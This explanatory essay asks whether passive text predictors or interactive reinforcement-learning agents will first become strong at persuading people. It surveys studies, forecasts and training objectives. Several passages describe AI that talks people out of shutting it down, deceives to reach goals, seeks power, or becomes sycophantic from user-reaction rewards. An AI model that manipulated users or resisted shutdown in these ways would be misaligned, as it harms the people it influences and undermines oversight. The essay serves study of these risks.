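# Will interactive agents or passive language models first become strong at influencing people?

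## What are passive language models and interactive agents?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. A passive language model has learned only from writing that existed before its training began. An interactive agent learns by acting and then receiving a signal that depends on what happened, which sometimes includes whether a person clicked, replied or changed their mind. Which kind of learning will first produce systems that are strong at influencing people is an open question. The question is also unclear, because nearly every AI product on sale in 2026 has learned in both ways.

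### Learning from text

Developers first collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model processes a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the loss on that passage slightly lower. Engineers call this stage pretraining.

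A text predictor is passive in the sense that its outputs don't affect the text it learns from. Whatever it predicts, the next token is the one some author already wrote, and its training doesn't use readers' reactions to its own words.

Few developers publish details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and finally on a shorter run of long documents. For the larger model, this took about 47 of the project's 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. The resulting model, Olmo 3 Base, is a text predictor, but the developers deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the later training text. A purer example is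 the model that the talkie-lm project trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when there were no chatbot transcripts to include.

A base model, which only predicts text, is a poor conversational partner by default. *From Tokens To Agents*, a 2026 guide for researchers, shows one treating an instruction as text to complete. If a user asks a question, a base model may add three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. It can still hold a live conversation if the user formats the prompt as a transcript and lets the model write one speaker's lines.

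### Learning from ratings and rewards

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes the company's usual process. OpenAI first trains the pretrained model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict text, but on a narrower, higher-quality set of text. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

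The scores often come from a second network, the reward model. People pick the better of two replies, and after thousands of such comparisons the reward model can predict which reply a person would prefer. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, which they call preference tuning. When a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, no human judgement is necessary.

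*What Broke & Why*, a 2026 handbook on post-training, explains that reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts a model already makes. An interactive learner built on a language model therefore starts from what the model learned in pretraining. Passive and interactive learning are stages in building one system at least as often as they are competing designs.

A rating also does not measure a reply's effect on people. Annotators choose the better of two replies, usually under written guidelines, but do not report whether the reply they chose changed their opinion or led them to give money.

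### What turns a model into an agent

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent takes in information about its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the consequences, and repeats this until it reaches a goal or uses up a budget. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding planning, tools and memory, according to *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025).

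To turn a language model into an agent, a person writes a goal into its instructions. When the model uses a tool, it outputs a command in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model carries out the command, for example by opening a web page or sending an email, and adds the result to the model's input. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the software also lets it save notes and retrieve them later. Developers can do all this without changing the model's parameters.

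*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions, including goal-directedness, planning, autonomy, and learning from the difference between expected and actual outcomes. It notes that researchers do not usually call an image classifier an agent, since it takes no action beyond predicting and categorising. Because agency has several dimensions, a system can score high on planning and autonomy while learning nothing from the people it interacts with.

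### Five types of system

Anyone claiming that "agents" or "language models" are better at influence therefore needs to specify how the system learned and how people used it. Most systems researchers have built fall into five types, which can be ordered from least to most interactive.

A text predictor, such as Olmo 3 Base, has only been pretrained. A chat assistant, such as Olmo 3 Instruct, has also been trained on example replies, ratings and checkable tasks, but not on whether it changed anyone's mind or behavior. The chat version of the pre-1931 model is also a chat assistant. It learned manners from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, and then from another AI model's judgments.

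A model trained on people's reactions learns from what users do in response to it. Recommendation systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see online, learned this way from clicks and watch time before chatbots did. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) reports that several large platforms seemed to be considering a move to reinforcement learning on longer-term measures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a reward model that was trained on user interactions on the Chai platform and used to reject unpromising replies before anyone saw them. Users' behaviour affected which replies were shown but did not change the language model that wrote them.

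Meta has trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. Users can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then used it in reinforcement learning alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. When hearts were weighted most heavily, users in a live test gave 28% more of them. Hearts measure emotional approval, which is quite different from persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) came closer to persuasion by training a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each turn would shift a person's belief.

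A chat assistant can become a model trained on people's reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals for an update of GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. Outsiders could not have told from the product that the type of training had changed. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable.

Models can practice without humans, either in games or on simulated people. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. For conversation, the practice partner is a user simulator, a second language model that plays the human. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning and some 2,700 training cases to train a model with about three billion parameters to persuade an eight-billion-parameter model. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable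 Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the training software estimates the simulated person's belief from the simulator's internal probabilities and rewards the model at every turn according to how that belief changed. Such practice is fast and inexpensive, but a simulated person may yield to things that would not persuade a real one.

A tool-using agent works through many steps, sometimes over days or weeks. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius could search the web for products and use email to request restocking and contact wholesalers, and it had to set prices and avoid bankruptcy. In a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and better tools, but it did not train any model to be a shopkeeper. Claudius dealt with people constantly, relying on its training as a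 general chat assistant.

This last type is defined by how people use it, whereas the other four differ in how they learned. An agent can also run for days with almost no human contact. When Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over 11 days, the only human input was an occasional instruction from one researcher, and success was determined by a proof checker. Long autonomous work like this is evidence of persistence but not of skill with people.

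### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense used here, means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which works through reasons the other person can inspect, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. It classes deception as manipulation through false beliefs. Other writers use "persuasion" only for the honest kind. The broad sense is more practical for experiments, because a model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix rational persuasion and manipulation, and researchers dispute where the line between them falls (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

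An example from Carroll and colleagues helps distinguish persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion. Someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. A rail company's chatbot could have the same goal. If it discloses whom it works for and gives the prices, journey times and accident rates of both options, it is persuading the traveller. If it leaves out the accident rates and dwells on the crashes, it is manipulating them, even if everything it says is true. The true stories are also deception if they are meant to make the traveller think flying is more dangerous than it is. If the traveller knows flying is safe and is simply frightened, they are only manipulation. Falsely saying the flight is cancelled is deception under any definition. Cancelling the ticket would be coercion, because it removes the option of flying without influencing the traveller's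 reasoning.

Carroll and colleagues sort such cases by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raised its reward, or lowered its penalty, in training, as it would if the rail chatbot scored points for abandoned flights. It has intent if its behaviour looks like planning towards a result, for example if the chatbot would switch to another story when the crashes had no effect. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which the traveller is unaware of how the chatbot is trying to influence them. The influence is harmful if the traveller would have been better off without it.

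None of the four criteria is enough on its own to define manipulation. Covertness is the most plausible requirement, since a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. Including harm makes the definition depend on contested values. An incentive to change people's beliefs isn't necessarily manipulative, since a program that chooses the order of pupils' mathematics exercises would be useless without one. Intent is hard to measure, but a definition without it would include accidents, such as a harmful reply that a model happened to try once during training.

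The most important difference to consider between passive and interactive systems is their incentive to influence people. A text predictor can produce manipulative language without this incentive by imitating the novels and adverts in its training data. A model trained on people's reactions may have the incentive but too little data or capacity to learn to act on it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) separates process harm, the attempt to bypass a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The study counts manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and separately records what participants come to believe and do. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict success, so counting them is a poor way to measure a model's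 power to influence people.

### Three levels of ability

One-conversation persuasion means shifting a stated opinion in a single sitting. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The effect is the average shift, in percentage points, compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral. General chat models, steered by a prompt, beat champion debaters on this measure.

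Costly action means getting someone to give money, effort or access. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) counted a petition as signed only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to give up part of a bonus of about three pounds or dollars. Both studies asked for little. Getting an employee to hand over a password belongs to the same level, but research ethics rule out much of what a realistic test would involve.

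Sustained influence means steering people towards a goal over weeks while adapting to their resistance. For example, a fraudster might spend months earning someone's trust before mentioning money. This kind of influence requires memory and persistence, and to measure it, experimenters must keep participants in a study for as long as the influence lasts.

There is some evidence that the levels do not move together. In the petition experiments, the effects on opinion and on signing were uncorrelated across 15 combinations of model and conversation type (r = 0.05) and across eight persuasion strategies (r = 0.18). Opinions moved most where people felt they had learned something, but this made no visible difference to signing. The conversations changed opinions among the unconvinced, while the gain in signatures came from existing supporters. Fifteen and eight data points are too few to establish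 that the two abilities are unrelated, and the eight strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that a correlation would have been hard to find. Still, a system whose advantage is the many facts it learned in pretraining could lead at persuading people in one conversation without leading at getting them to act.

A further difficulty for sustained influence is the horizon, or how far ahead the rewarded consequences of an action lie. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a recommendation system cannot addict anyone with one video, but one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually. Meta's hearts reward a single reply. Han and colleagues considered whether users return on later days as a possible signal, but warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model. An interactive learner with a horizon of one reply has therefore had no direct practice at steering people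 over weeks, and neither has a text predictor given email and a notebook.

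## Who has forecast which would come first?

Almost nobody has directly forecast whether text predictors or interactive learners will first become strong at influencing people. Forecasters usually compared persuasion with other capabilities, such as general intelligence, long-range planning or mathematics. Their reasons are relevant to the two kinds of learning, but most comparisons between the two are inferences from those reasons.

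Predictions that persuasion will not need "agents" are particularly easy to misread. The forecasters had in mind systems that do not plan over long periods but do learn from people's reactions. Of the forecasters below, only Geoffrey Hinton bases his case solely on what systems learn by reading.

### Tools and agents

The oldest of these arguments is about AI in general. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and since expanded, responds to a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to giving information. Holden Karnofsky introduced the idea of such a "tool AI" in 2011, using Google Maps as his example. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, the driver decides whether to take it, and tricking anyone would serve no purpose.

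Branwen expected agents, which act on their own and learn by reinforcement, to beat these tools, partly for economic reasons. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast, so firms will want to remove the supervisor. He mentions that YouTube has already made a similar change, from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to using reinforcement learning.

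His other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study and which experiment to run next, while a tool learns only from the data its developers supply. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by only communicating. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of experimenting to outweigh the losses.

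Branwen's essay contains no forecast about persuasion. If its argument carries over to persuasion, a system that tries things on people and learns from the results should overtake one that only reads. The argument's assumption about data is its weak point, because people's reactions are much slower and more expensive to collect than moves in a game. Branwen also conceded that he had thought the risk that a tool might develop dangerous plans of its own was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, could play the part of an agent.

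### Persuasion as a short-horizon skill

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, thought strong persuasion might not require such agents. In November 2020 he discussed persuasion tools that already existed in weak form, including recommendation feeds, chatbots, and software that tests messages on different audiences. He also imagined a "coach" that would advise a human persuader. He thought these tools could become powerful before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

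His main reason was that persuasion tools improve with data collection and AI, which were both advancing rapidly. Human persuaders also never get enough attempts to refine a complicated strategy for one type of person, but a system with data from millions of conversations does. And language models were making it easy to measure traits such as a person's ideology, so developers could train systems to change those traits. But he expected gradual progress, partly offset by better defences. He gave only a 5% chance that persuasion tools would turn out to matter more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

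Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021) is more specific. It is a fictional history written year by year, and he fully expected reality to diverge from it. In its version of 2024, large models are still poor agents that lose track of their own notes, but organisations are already fine-tuning them to persuade. Political campaigns reward models when random polling shows that their content shifts opinion in the desired direction. Chatbot companies reward theirs partly for convincing users to hold "better views".

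In Kokotajlo's story, competent agents arrive one or two years after models trained on people's reactions. In 2025 developers train a model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts, partly by having it play large numbers of people. In 2026 the same technology makes AI assistants useful. Plain text generation matters in the story mainly because it lets governments produce propaganda more cheaply.

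He later identified a difficulty with this sequence. In an interview published as Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said that AI propaganda had not spread as much as he feared, although he was very unsure how large its effect had been. He pointed out that a company training a model this way would have to measure whether a person was actually being influenced and use that measurement as the reward. Collier added that this is especially hard on the timescales reinforcement learning needs.

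Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, set out the case for early persuasion in more detail in *Risks from AI persuasion* (December 2021), which draws heavily on ideas from another researcher, Carl Shulman. She defined three abilities and counted a system as having one if it succeeded with about half of its users.

- **Highly competent persuasion.** A person talks to a charismatic avatar for as long as they like, after being warned that it may lie and can fake videos. They come away trusting it more than their other sources of information, and still do so over the next few days unless another system talks them out of it.
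- **Companion bot.** A person chats freely with a persona designed for them and, after some months, has an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and its operator controls which opinions it conveys.
- **Assistant bot.** An assistant is so reliable on everyday matters, where its user can check the answers, that the user trusts it over friends on matters they cannot check. They let it filter their news and become locked in to the product.

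All three require much more than a shift of a few points on an opinion scale. Barnes estimated the probability that each would be technically possible at least a year before AI could do long-horizon strategic planning, assuming about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in the field. Her estimates were 15% for highly competent persuasion and 30% for each of the two bots. She called them "very made-up numbers".

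These are probabilities of a gap between two abilities, so a low figure could mean that she expected strong planning to follow persuasion within a few months, not that she thought persuasion was out of reach. She comes closest to defining the planning milestone when she describes AI that can make general plans across different domains over months, for example by automating 90% of a chief executive's job. Her reasons for optimism about the technology concerned the next 5 to 10 years, which is 2026 to 2031.

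Barnes's main reason was that conversations last only minutes or hours. Even if the reward depends on what a person thinks several days later, she argued, learning to persuade is a much easier reinforcement learning problem than learning to act in the world over days or years. Developers can start by training a model to imitate skilled human persuaders, then get quick feedback from the attitudes people express, from tests of rival adverts, or from people paid to chat and report their opinions. She estimated that $100 million would pay for some 30 million short conversations. She also guessed that much of persuasion consists of standard tactics, such as rhetorical flourish and faked empathy or group membership, which suit language models better than long, consistent argument does.

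She thought one conversation would not have to convince anybody permanently, as long as the person trusted the system as a source of advice and returned to it before the effect wore off.

Barnes considered the opposing evidence. Our ancestors were probably under strong evolutionary pressure to avoid being manipulated, which suggests that few easy tricks are left to find. Attempts such as MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research programme, had little success. Political canvassing has small effects, and only about 5% of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. The obvious reward signal, what people report just after a conversation, is also flawed because it may not match what they believe or will act on. In response to the small effects, she argued that personalised human attention has always been scarce. Months with an AI companion might be more like having an opinionated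 spouse than being visited by a canvasser.

Barnes describes a persuader that begins by imitating people and then learns from their reactions. This makes it an interactive learner with a short horizon, which she compares with long-horizon planners. She gives no odds for a model trained only on text.

### Hinton and Altman

Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thought AI would learn to manipulate people mainly by reading. At a conference in May 2023, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said that AI could learn this from every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote. He repeated the point that October in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). Asked why people could not simply switch off a malevolent system, he said it would be able to talk them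 out of it. In a later interview, quoted in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, he said that models had learned these skills "just from trying to predict the next word", because people's writing contains so much manipulation to copy. He also cited studies in which AI was as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better when both the AI and the human manipulator could see the target's Facebook page.

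In 2023, Hinton forecast that AI models would be very good at manipulation if they became much smarter than people, but he gave no date. The AI he worried about had learned to influence people from text, but used that skill as an agent that could set its own subgoals and had found that gaining control helps with most of them. His forecast therefore supports passive learning as the source of the skill, but gives little reason to think passive systems are the ones to fear.

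Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast in a social media post on 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He didn't say there when or why this would happen, or describe the system. Unlike Barnes, who compared persuasion with planning, Altman compared it with general ability, so his forecast could come true whether the system learned passively or through interaction.

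He came closer to naming a mechanism two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). About six months before the recording, OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up clicks. Altman described an accidental AI takeover in which the whole world talks to one model, the model keeps learning from those conversations, and it subtly convinces people of something. He said he found this scarier than misuse or a deliberate takeover. His scenario involves interactive learning at a very large scale, but he put no probability on it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

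### Skill and motive

Two essays from 2026 returned to the argument that agents would come first. Both discuss how an AI could come to be rewarded for influencing people.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, distinguished two ways a system can do something impressive. It can imitate skilled humans, which is where he thinks language models get nearly all their abilities, or it can search for whatever actions bring about a desired result, as reinforcement learning agents do. He expects imitators to be about as decent as the people they imitate, but he expects searchers to lie and cheat whenever that helps them get the result, because a penalty for lying teaches them only that getting caught is bad. He thinks nobody knows how to prevent this.

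Byrnes believes that language models as they now work will never reach superintelligence. He thinks a different type of AI will probably get there, and that anyone who does get language models that far will have turned them into searchers too. He gives no date. A reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so it is less certain than it was that their abilities come mostly from imitation. The two types Byrnes describes may therefore already be merging, which matters for influence as well.

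In *power seeking agents will likely be developed* (May 2026), Alec Harris distinguished similarly between pretraining, which gives a model no incentive to consider how its words affect the future, and reinforcement learning, which credits each action for its contribution to the final reward. Harris argued that systems become more likely to seek power as developers spend more of their computing budget on reinforcement learning, set longer tasks, and choose tasks that need more general problem-solving, perhaps with feedback from the real world.

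He thought that current models have some protection against this, because pretraining comes first and seems to have a deeper effect, and because acting like a helpful person rarely interferes with doing a task well. But he expected developers to overcome that protection with further training, because systems that pursue results are useful for making money and speeding up AI research, and a laboratory that held back could lose its lead.

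Neither essay forecasts skill at persuasion, and Harris does not discuss persuasion. The link to persuasion is an inference. An AI that seeks power will often need people's help or permission, so influence would be useful to it, and long-horizon training might reward it for getting better at influencing people.

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Barnes and Hinton were forecasting a skill, while Byrnes and Harris were forecasting an incentive. A system can have one without the other, so Byrnes and Harris could be right about which systems will try to influence people, and Hinton could be right about where the ability comes from.

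### Doubts about both kinds

Some people expect neither kind of system to become strong at influence soon. One argument, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026, is that even very advanced AI will have poor social skills because current AI gets almost no practice with people. It learns by reading about them and from reward models based on their preferences, which may teach it to predict what people will do but not how to step into a conversation and change it. To learn that, it would have to practise on large numbers of paid people, which is expensive, or on a substitute such as other AI systems, which may not respond as people do.

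Of the forecasts, this one comes closest to directly comparing learning from interaction with learning from reading. Its argument is that systems learn social skill better from interaction, but learning from reading costs less, so progress is slow either way. The argument has two exceptions. General intelligence might bring social skill without much practice, and a system might persuade people through superior knowledge without much social skill.

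On the second exception, one reply cited the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which chat models beat champion debaters, largely by supplying more information faster. Another reply addressed the cost of practice. It suggested that companies already hold useful data, because in some of their users' conversations a person must state an opinion, hear arguments against it and end by saying that they are convinced.

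*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a superintelligent AI would not need extraordinary persuasive ability to take power. The AI could back a range of ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress, and the essay's author thinks Lenin and Bonaparte show that this is possible. The author also cites people who harmed themselves while deluded about a chatbot as evidence that some humans are already easy to influence. A commenter thought society was more resilient than the author did, because people notice new tricks and adapt to them in a way that software does not.

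The commenter guessed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, programming and other subjects with checkable answers long before it became superhuman at persuasion, unless AI suddenly began speeding up its own progress. The commenter reasoned that persuading others has long affected how many children people had, so evolution would have favored people who were good at it, but not people who were good at mathematics. Barnes used evolution to argue that people are hard to persuade, whereas the commenter used it to argue that people are hard to beat at persuading. An AI could influence many people without being better at it than the best humans, so the commenter's argument leaves more room for harmful influence than Barnes's does.

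The commenter was unsure about this, because language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and effective comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might improve persuasion too, though the feedback would be slow. Another reader replied that people who post on r/changemyview expect a reasoned debate, so success there may not reflect the kind of ability a cult leader has.

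Someone in the same discussion also suggested that a system able to simulate a person accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that worked. This might weaken the case for practice on real people. A good text predictor already simulates people to some degree, so if the suggestion is right, better prediction would itself supply the practice, and the cost of hiring humans would matter less. It is unknown how accurate the simulation would have to be. One reader, who doubted that persuasion depends mainly on choosing the right argument, still found the idea hard to answer.

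### The forecasts in order of date

The table gives each forecast's timing and a result that would count against it. The last column shows whether the forecasters made the comparison themselves or it only follows from their reasons.

| Forecast | System expected to get there | By when | What would count against it | Reading compared with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, 2016 | Agents that learn by acting | No date | Text predictors keep pace at persuasion with systems that have plenty of data on people's reactions | Inferred; the essay is about agents in general |
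| Kokotajlo, November 2020 | Persuasion tools refined on large amounts of audience data | Possibly before AGI, by gradual steps | People's defences improve as fast as the tools | Inferred |
| Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like*, August 2021 | Chatbots and content models rewarded for changing opinions | From 2024, growing until 2026 | Competent agents arrive while such training is still rare or ineffective | Partly stated: persuaders trained on reactions come before capable agents |
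| Barnes, *Risks from AI persuasion*, December 2021 | Short-horizon systems trained on human feedback | 15%, 30% and 30% for arrival at least a year before long-horizon planning | AI plans well over months while people still trust it no more than their other sources | Stated for short and long horizons only |
| Hinton, Brown and CBS News, 2023 | Models that learned from text, once they are smarter than people | No date | Text predictors grow more capable without becoming more persuasive | Inferred; he did not discuss learning from reactions |
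| Altman, University of Birmingham, October 2023 | Not specified | Well before superhuman general intelligence | AI surpasses people across most intellectual work and is still an ordinary persuader | None |
| Altman, Conversations with Tyler, October 2025 | One widely used model that keeps learning from its users | No date | Continued learning from users leaves their opinions unchanged | Inferred |
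| Byrnes, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, February 2026 | Agents that search for actions to reach a goal | No date | Models trained mainly by imitation deceive people for their own ends, or strong agents turn out honest without special measures | Stated for honesty, inferred for persuasive skill |
| Harris, *power seeking agents will likely be developed*, May 2026 | Models with much long-horizon reinforcement learning | "Eventually" | Longer and more varied training brings no increase in power-seeking | Stated for power-seeking, inferred for persuasion |
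| The argument from lack of practice, 2026 | Neither kind soon | No date | A system with little practice on people gets them to take costly actions, or practice on simulated people carries over to real ones | Stated: reading teaches prediction, and practice would teach intervention |
| Comment under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, undated | Neither kind soon | Long after superhuman mathematics | AI out-persuades the best humans, outside structured debate, before or soon after it surpasses them at mathematics | None |

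## Why might interaction teach influence sooner than text?

Forecasters who favoured interactive learners assumed that a system gets better at influencing people by trying things and seeing what happens. Comparing training objectives, the quantities that training tries to increase, makes this assumption more precise. Only the interactive learner's objective includes a person's reaction to the model's own words. Interactive learners therefore get information that text predictors lack, and sometimes an incentive to influence people. They may not learn faster, though, because people supply this information slowly.

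### What each kind of training maximises

The objective of a text predictor is to give high probability to text that already exists:

maximise Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it. The sum runs over the whole training text and is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed.

An interactive learner is in a state sₜ, such as the conversation so far, and takes an action aₜ, such as sending a reply. It then receives a reward rₜ. Its objective is the total reward it can expect:

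maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E is the average over conversations the model itself takes part in. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

| | Text predictor | Interactive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Words that training scores | Text that others have already written | The model's own replies |
| Source of the score | The next token in the text | Whatever follows the reply |
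| Role of people's reactions | More text to predict | Part of the reward, and part of the next state |

Text contains many examples of people reacting to words, such as characters in novels giving in to flattery and forum users conceding a point, but they are reacting to somebody else's words rather than the model's.

The standard formula for increasing expected reward, the policy gradient, shows where the reaction comes in:

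change in parameters ∝ E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The probability that the model gives reply aₜ in state sₜ is π(aₜ | sₜ). The gradient, written ∇, gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters to raise that probability fastest. The return, Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, is the total reward from that turn onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. For each reply the model gave, the training procedure calculates the adjustment that would make the reply more likely and multiplies that adjustment by the return. Developers usually subtract an average return first, so that replies with below-average results become less likely.

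Pretraining uses nearly the same formula, but with the author's token in place of the model's reply and a weight that is always 1. A fundraising letter that raised nothing therefore gets the same weight as one that raised a fortune.

A chat assistant's training falls between learning from text and learning from interaction. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that example replies train a model token by token, while ratings train it on whole responses and can also teach it what to avoid. The ratings give each response a weight in training, but that weight comes from a rater's opinion, not from any effect on the user.

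### Correlation and intervention

Records of what worked can also mislead. Suppose a body of text contains 2,000 fundraising letters and their results, and the fundraisers mostly sent pleading letters to past donors and factual letters to strangers.

| Letter | Past donors who gave | Strangers who gave | All who gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleading | 320 of 800 (40%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |
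| Factual | 100 of 200 (50%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) |

The factual letter does better with both groups, but the pleading letter looks twice as good overall because it went mainly to people who were likely to give anyway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Suppose someone asks a text predictor to write the kind of letter that brings in gifts. Of the 494 successful letters in the text, 330 were pleading, so a model that reproduces these proportions will write a pleading letter about two times in three. On a mailing list with equal numbers of past donors and strangers, its letters would succeed 24.7% of the time. Choosing the style by coin toss would succeed 25.8% of the time, and always sending the factual letter would succeed 29% of the time.

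A learner that sends its own letters can find out which style works better by assigning the two styles at random, which breaks the link between a letter's style and who receives it. On the evenly mixed list, the pleading letter succeeds with 22.5% of people (the average of 40% and 5%) and the factual letter with 29% (the average of 50% and 8%). The learner needs about 700 letters of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Sending the 700 pleading letters would bring the charity about 45 fewer gifts than sending factual ones.

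*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. A predictor learns the probability of a result given that someone took an action. To choose its own actions well, it needs the probability of the result if it takes the action itself. The two probabilities can differ when something hidden affected the original choice.

Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's records learns that opening a box always leads to a prize. If the model then picks a box without knowing where the prize is, it predicts success with certainty, though its real chance is one half. A model that learns from transcripts of good salespeople could make the same mistake. It could copy the bold offer of a saleswoman who knew that her customer was ready to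 buy, and then treat its own boldness as a sign that its customer is ready too.

The problem disappears if the text reveals the hidden fact. For example, if letters to past donors begin by thanking them for last year's gift, a reader can separate the groups and calculate 22.5% and 29% without sending anything. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often identify the situation well enough to limit the error. How much text can teach about interventions is an empirical question. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that purely passive training can sometimes teach strategies for experimenting.

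### Credit for results that come later

Influence often takes several steps. Suppose a fundraising chatbot asks about a person's family in its third turn, which builds rapport, and the person donates ten turns later. If raters score each reply on its own, the donation doesn't affect the third turn's score, and they might prefer a more direct reply. Policy gradient training with a discount of 0.9 credits that turn with 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of the reward from the donation. With a discount of 0.99, the turn gets about 0.90 of it.

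The formula also gives credit to turns that did not help. A clumsy remark just before the gift gets 0.9 of the reward, more than twice as much as the question about the family. We can only tell that the question helped by averaging over many conversations, some with it and some without. For example, Meta's users often add heart reactions at the end of a pleasant chat, and Han and colleagues found that models trained too strongly on these reactions began adding sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

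A rater who believes that rapport will help later could reward it immediately. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method based on this principle, which they intend as a safety measure. The model maximises only the reward for its current step, but part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The model can make long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer, because the reward never includes actual results. They warn that the method may also miss good strategies that people don't understand. They compare this to a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which top players thought was a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant.

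A model trained on raters' judgements of persuasiveness learns what the raters think is persuasive. Only a model rewarded for actually changing people's minds or behaviour could discover a tactic that no rater would recognise as persuasive.

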